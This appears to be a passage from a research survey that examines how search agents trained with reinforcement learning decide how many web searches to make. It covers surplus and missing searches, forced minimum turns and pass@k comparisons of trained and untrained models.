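The agents trained on Natural Questions show this gap even though they saw almost no questions in training that needed several facts. A simple stopping rule could produce it. If an agent answers as soon as the answer appears in its search results, it will usually stop after one search on a single-fact question and continue on a multi-hop one, without judging in advance how hard either question is. The prompt already includes an instruction to search when the model lacks knowledge, so the model may follow such a rule to some extent even before training. The published averages cover only trained agents, so they do not show whether training created the gap, widened it or left it unchanged.

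### How many searches are enough?

To estimate how many searches a question needs, *AutoSearch* prompts an untrained model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to make a fixed number of searches. On Natural Questions, one search was nearly enough to reach the best accuracy. On the multi-hop set Bamboogle, accuracy peaked at three searches and then fell. The best number also varied by model. On Bamboogle, a 7B model's accuracy peaked at two searches, while a 3B model's was still improving at the highest number tested. Bamboogle is small, so the exact peaks are uncertain, but a fixed number of searches per fact is evidently too crude a standard.

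The paper also measures how often a trained agent could already have answered correctly before its last search. The 7B base Search-R1 agent could have done so on 31% to 32% of questions in each multi-hop set and 7% to 13% in each single-fact set. Some of the searches agents add on harder questions are therefore surplus. If each of these questions involved one surplus search, that would explain about 0.2 of the 0.86 additional searches this agent averaged on multi-hop questions, leaving most of the gap. Some of the surplus searches may also have been sensible checks.

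### Too many searches and too few

An agent can average the right number of searches and still make the wrong number on every question. Suppose it can answer half of its questions from memory and needs two searches for each of the others. If it always searches once, it averages 1.0, the same as if it had made the right number of searches on every question.

An agent can also make both errors in one episode. It might search needlessly for a film's director, whom it already knows, and then rely on a false memory of the director's nationality instead of searching for it.

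*Search Wisely* (2025) examines trained agents step by step and finds that they search both when they don't need to and too little when they do. The search was unnecessary in 20.2% of R1-Searcher's search steps and 27.7% of Search-R1's. Among steps without a search, 63% of R1-Searcher's and 34% of Search-R1's contained errors. These rates rely on other language models, with QwQ-32B as the judge and GPT-4o supplying reference answers.

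The error rates probably overstate how often the agents should have searched. A step without a search can go wrong because the agent misread an earlier result or reasoned badly, and another search might not have helped. R1-Searcher made fewer unnecessary searches and more errors, as we would expect if it relied more on its memory, but the two agents differ in too many other ways to confirm that this is the reason.

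*Search Wisely* attributes both problems to the model's poor sense of what it knows. To test this, it sampled five responses to each question from 3B Search-R1 agents and ranked the responses by how confidently the agent had written its search queries. For the base agent trained with PPO, the most confident responses were correct 15.2% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 11.4% for the least confident. The difference was smaller on 2WikiMultiHopQA (18.4% and 16.8%) and absent on Bamboogle and MuSiQue. This only weakly supports the explanation, because an agent may also write more confident queries on easier questions, or on easier steps within a question.

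Evidence gathered during training points more clearly to a general habit of searching, whether or not the question needs it. When *SAAS* trained an agent with a reward for the answer alone, episodes without any search had almost disappeared by step 50. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence kept rising, to about 50%. Meanwhile, the share of questions the model could answer from memory rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so an agent that searched only when it needed to would have started to skip more searches.

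The finished 7B Search-R1 agent in the same paper makes both errors. It searched on 82.8% of the questions it could answer from memory, and on 97.9% of such questions in Natural Questions. But it averaged 1.38 searches on MuSiQue, where every question needs at least two facts, so it must often have stopped after one search. One search can occasionally return two facts, but the agent answered only 16.8% of MuSiQue questions correctly.

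The 7B SAAS agent, which was penalized for unnecessary searches, averaged about 0.8 searches on single-fact questions and 1.1 on multi-hop questions, compared with 1.2 and 1.3 for Search-R1. Most of the reduction was therefore on single-fact questions, where searches were least useful. The SAAS agent also had higher average accuracy (48.7% against 42.9%), though this may be partly because it earned partial credit for its answers. The result still suggests that a 7B model can learn to search more selectively than it does when rewarded only for its answers.

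*Beyond Outcome Reward* found more obvious faults, namely skipped searches and repeated or invalid queries, in 23.36% of an answer-only 3B agent's episodes. The agent retrieved the correct answer in 43% of these episodes, compared with 64% of the others, and answered correctly in 20%, compared with 52%. Hard questions could cause both the faults and the failures, so removing the faults might help less than these differences suggest. When an agent was trained first to retrieve the answer and only then to give it, faulty episodes fell to 6.96%, but retrieval rose only from 59.5% to 64.5%.

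### Forcing an agent to continue

If agents sometimes stop too soon, making them continue should improve their answers. Gao and colleagues tested this by requiring their trained 32-billion-parameter ASearcher agent to use its tools for a minimum number of turns. Raising the minimum increased the agent's average accuracy across GAIA, xBench-DeepSearch and Frames (another set of questions that require several sources).

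The agent's weights were the same throughout, so the improvement came from the additional turns. On its own, the agent was still giving up too early on some questions, even after training had made its searches much longer. But the untrained models in *AutoSearch* got worse on Bamboogle when they had to search too often. Whether more turns help evidently depends on the questions and on what the agent can do with the results.

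For the same reason, the test doesn't show that the increase in searches during training caused the gain in accuracy. The agent gained 9.1 points on GAIA, 13.4 on xBench-DeepSearch and 12.0 on Frames, but training also changed how it wrote queries, summarised pages and reasoned about them. Better reading could have raised accuracy even with the original number of turns, or it could have made the additional turns useful.

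Many tool calls aren't enough by themselves, as another agent, Search-o1, shows. It uses the same underlying model, QwQ-32B, without further training, and scored 48.1% on GAIA and 63.6% on Frames, compared with 52.8% and 70.9% for the trained agent. On one GAIA question that Gao and colleagues examined, Search-o1 made many calls and found the right articles, but it overlooked key information in them and never corrected a wrong conclusion. The two agents also differ in design, so a cleaner test would force the untrained ASearcher agent to take the same minimum number of turns. If it improved as much as the trained agent did, longer searches alone could explain more of the gain.

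### More attempts or more searches

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied the number of attempts at a question and the number of search rounds allowed in each attempt. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning lets an agent solve new questions or only makes it more reliable on questions it could already solve. In earlier work on mathematics, untrained models caught up with trained ones when both got enough attempts, which supports the view that training only improves reliability.

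For each question and each limit on search rounds, they ran the agent *n* = 64 times. If *c* of these attempts are correct, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen attempts is correct is:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With *k* = 1, the formula gives ordinary accuracy, *c*/*n*. With *k* = 64, it gives 1 if the agent answered correctly at least once and 0 otherwise.

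The group trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 HotpotQA questions. Half were comparison questions, for which the agent can write both queries at the start. The other half were bridge questions, such as the nationality of a film's director, for which it must find the director before it can write the second query. Another version of the model learned to imitate example searches on the same 200 questions. The table gives results on 100 new questions of each type, with up to five search rounds:

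| Model | Bridge, one attempt | Bridge, 64 attempts | Comparison, one attempt | Comparison, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.3% | 77% | 18.6% | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 81% | 27.8% | 86% |
| Imitation | 27.4% | 73% | 39.8% | 85% |

On bridge questions, the agent was slightly less likely to succeed on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but it solved more questions at least once. It solved five that the untrained model never solved, and it never solved one that the untrained model had. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training extends what an agent can solve when it has to gather information in sequence.

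This conclusion rests on small numbers. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. A model with a 2% chance of solving a question on each attempt would also fail all 64 attempts about 27% of the time, so 64 failures don't prove that it can't solve the question. The contrast with imitation is stronger. The reinforcement-learning agent solved nine bridge questions that the imitation agent never did, and the reverse happened only once. Each method had only one complete run.

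Even if the gain is real, it did not come from more rounds of searching. On bridge questions, both the untrained and the trained agent improved little after two search rounds, and Zhai and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "does not teach the agent to chain more retrievals". In the five newly solved questions, the untrained agent typically found the linking fact but failed to turn it into a good second query. The trained agent began with almost the same search, then copied the linking name directly into its second query.

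That account explains only part of the results, because the trained agent also did better when it could not use one search to plan another. With 64 attempts at the bridge questions, it solved 71% with one search round, compared with 67% for the untrained agent, and 9% with no searches, compared with 3%. Some of its advantage must come from reading results better or answering better.

On comparison questions, allowing more rounds lowered accuracy. When the limit rose from two rounds to five, the untrained agent's accuracy on a single attempt fell from 31.6% to 18.6%, while the trained agent's fell only from 29.9% to 27.8%. The trained agent was therefore ahead only under the higher limit, possibly because it had learned to stop and answer. If so, the improvement came from fewer searches. But Zhai and colleagues varied only the number of rounds allowed and did not report how many the agents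 used as training went on, so their study can't show whether accuracy changed with the number of rounds used.

To establish such a link, researchers would need to train two agents from the same starting model and keep the number of searches at its original level in only one of them. Capping searches only after training would be a poor substitute, because an agent that has learned to search four times may fail when the software stops it sooner, as happened in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues made the closest existing comparison when they continued training with limits of 10 and 128 turns, but it doesn't settle the question because the low limit may have made their agent worse.
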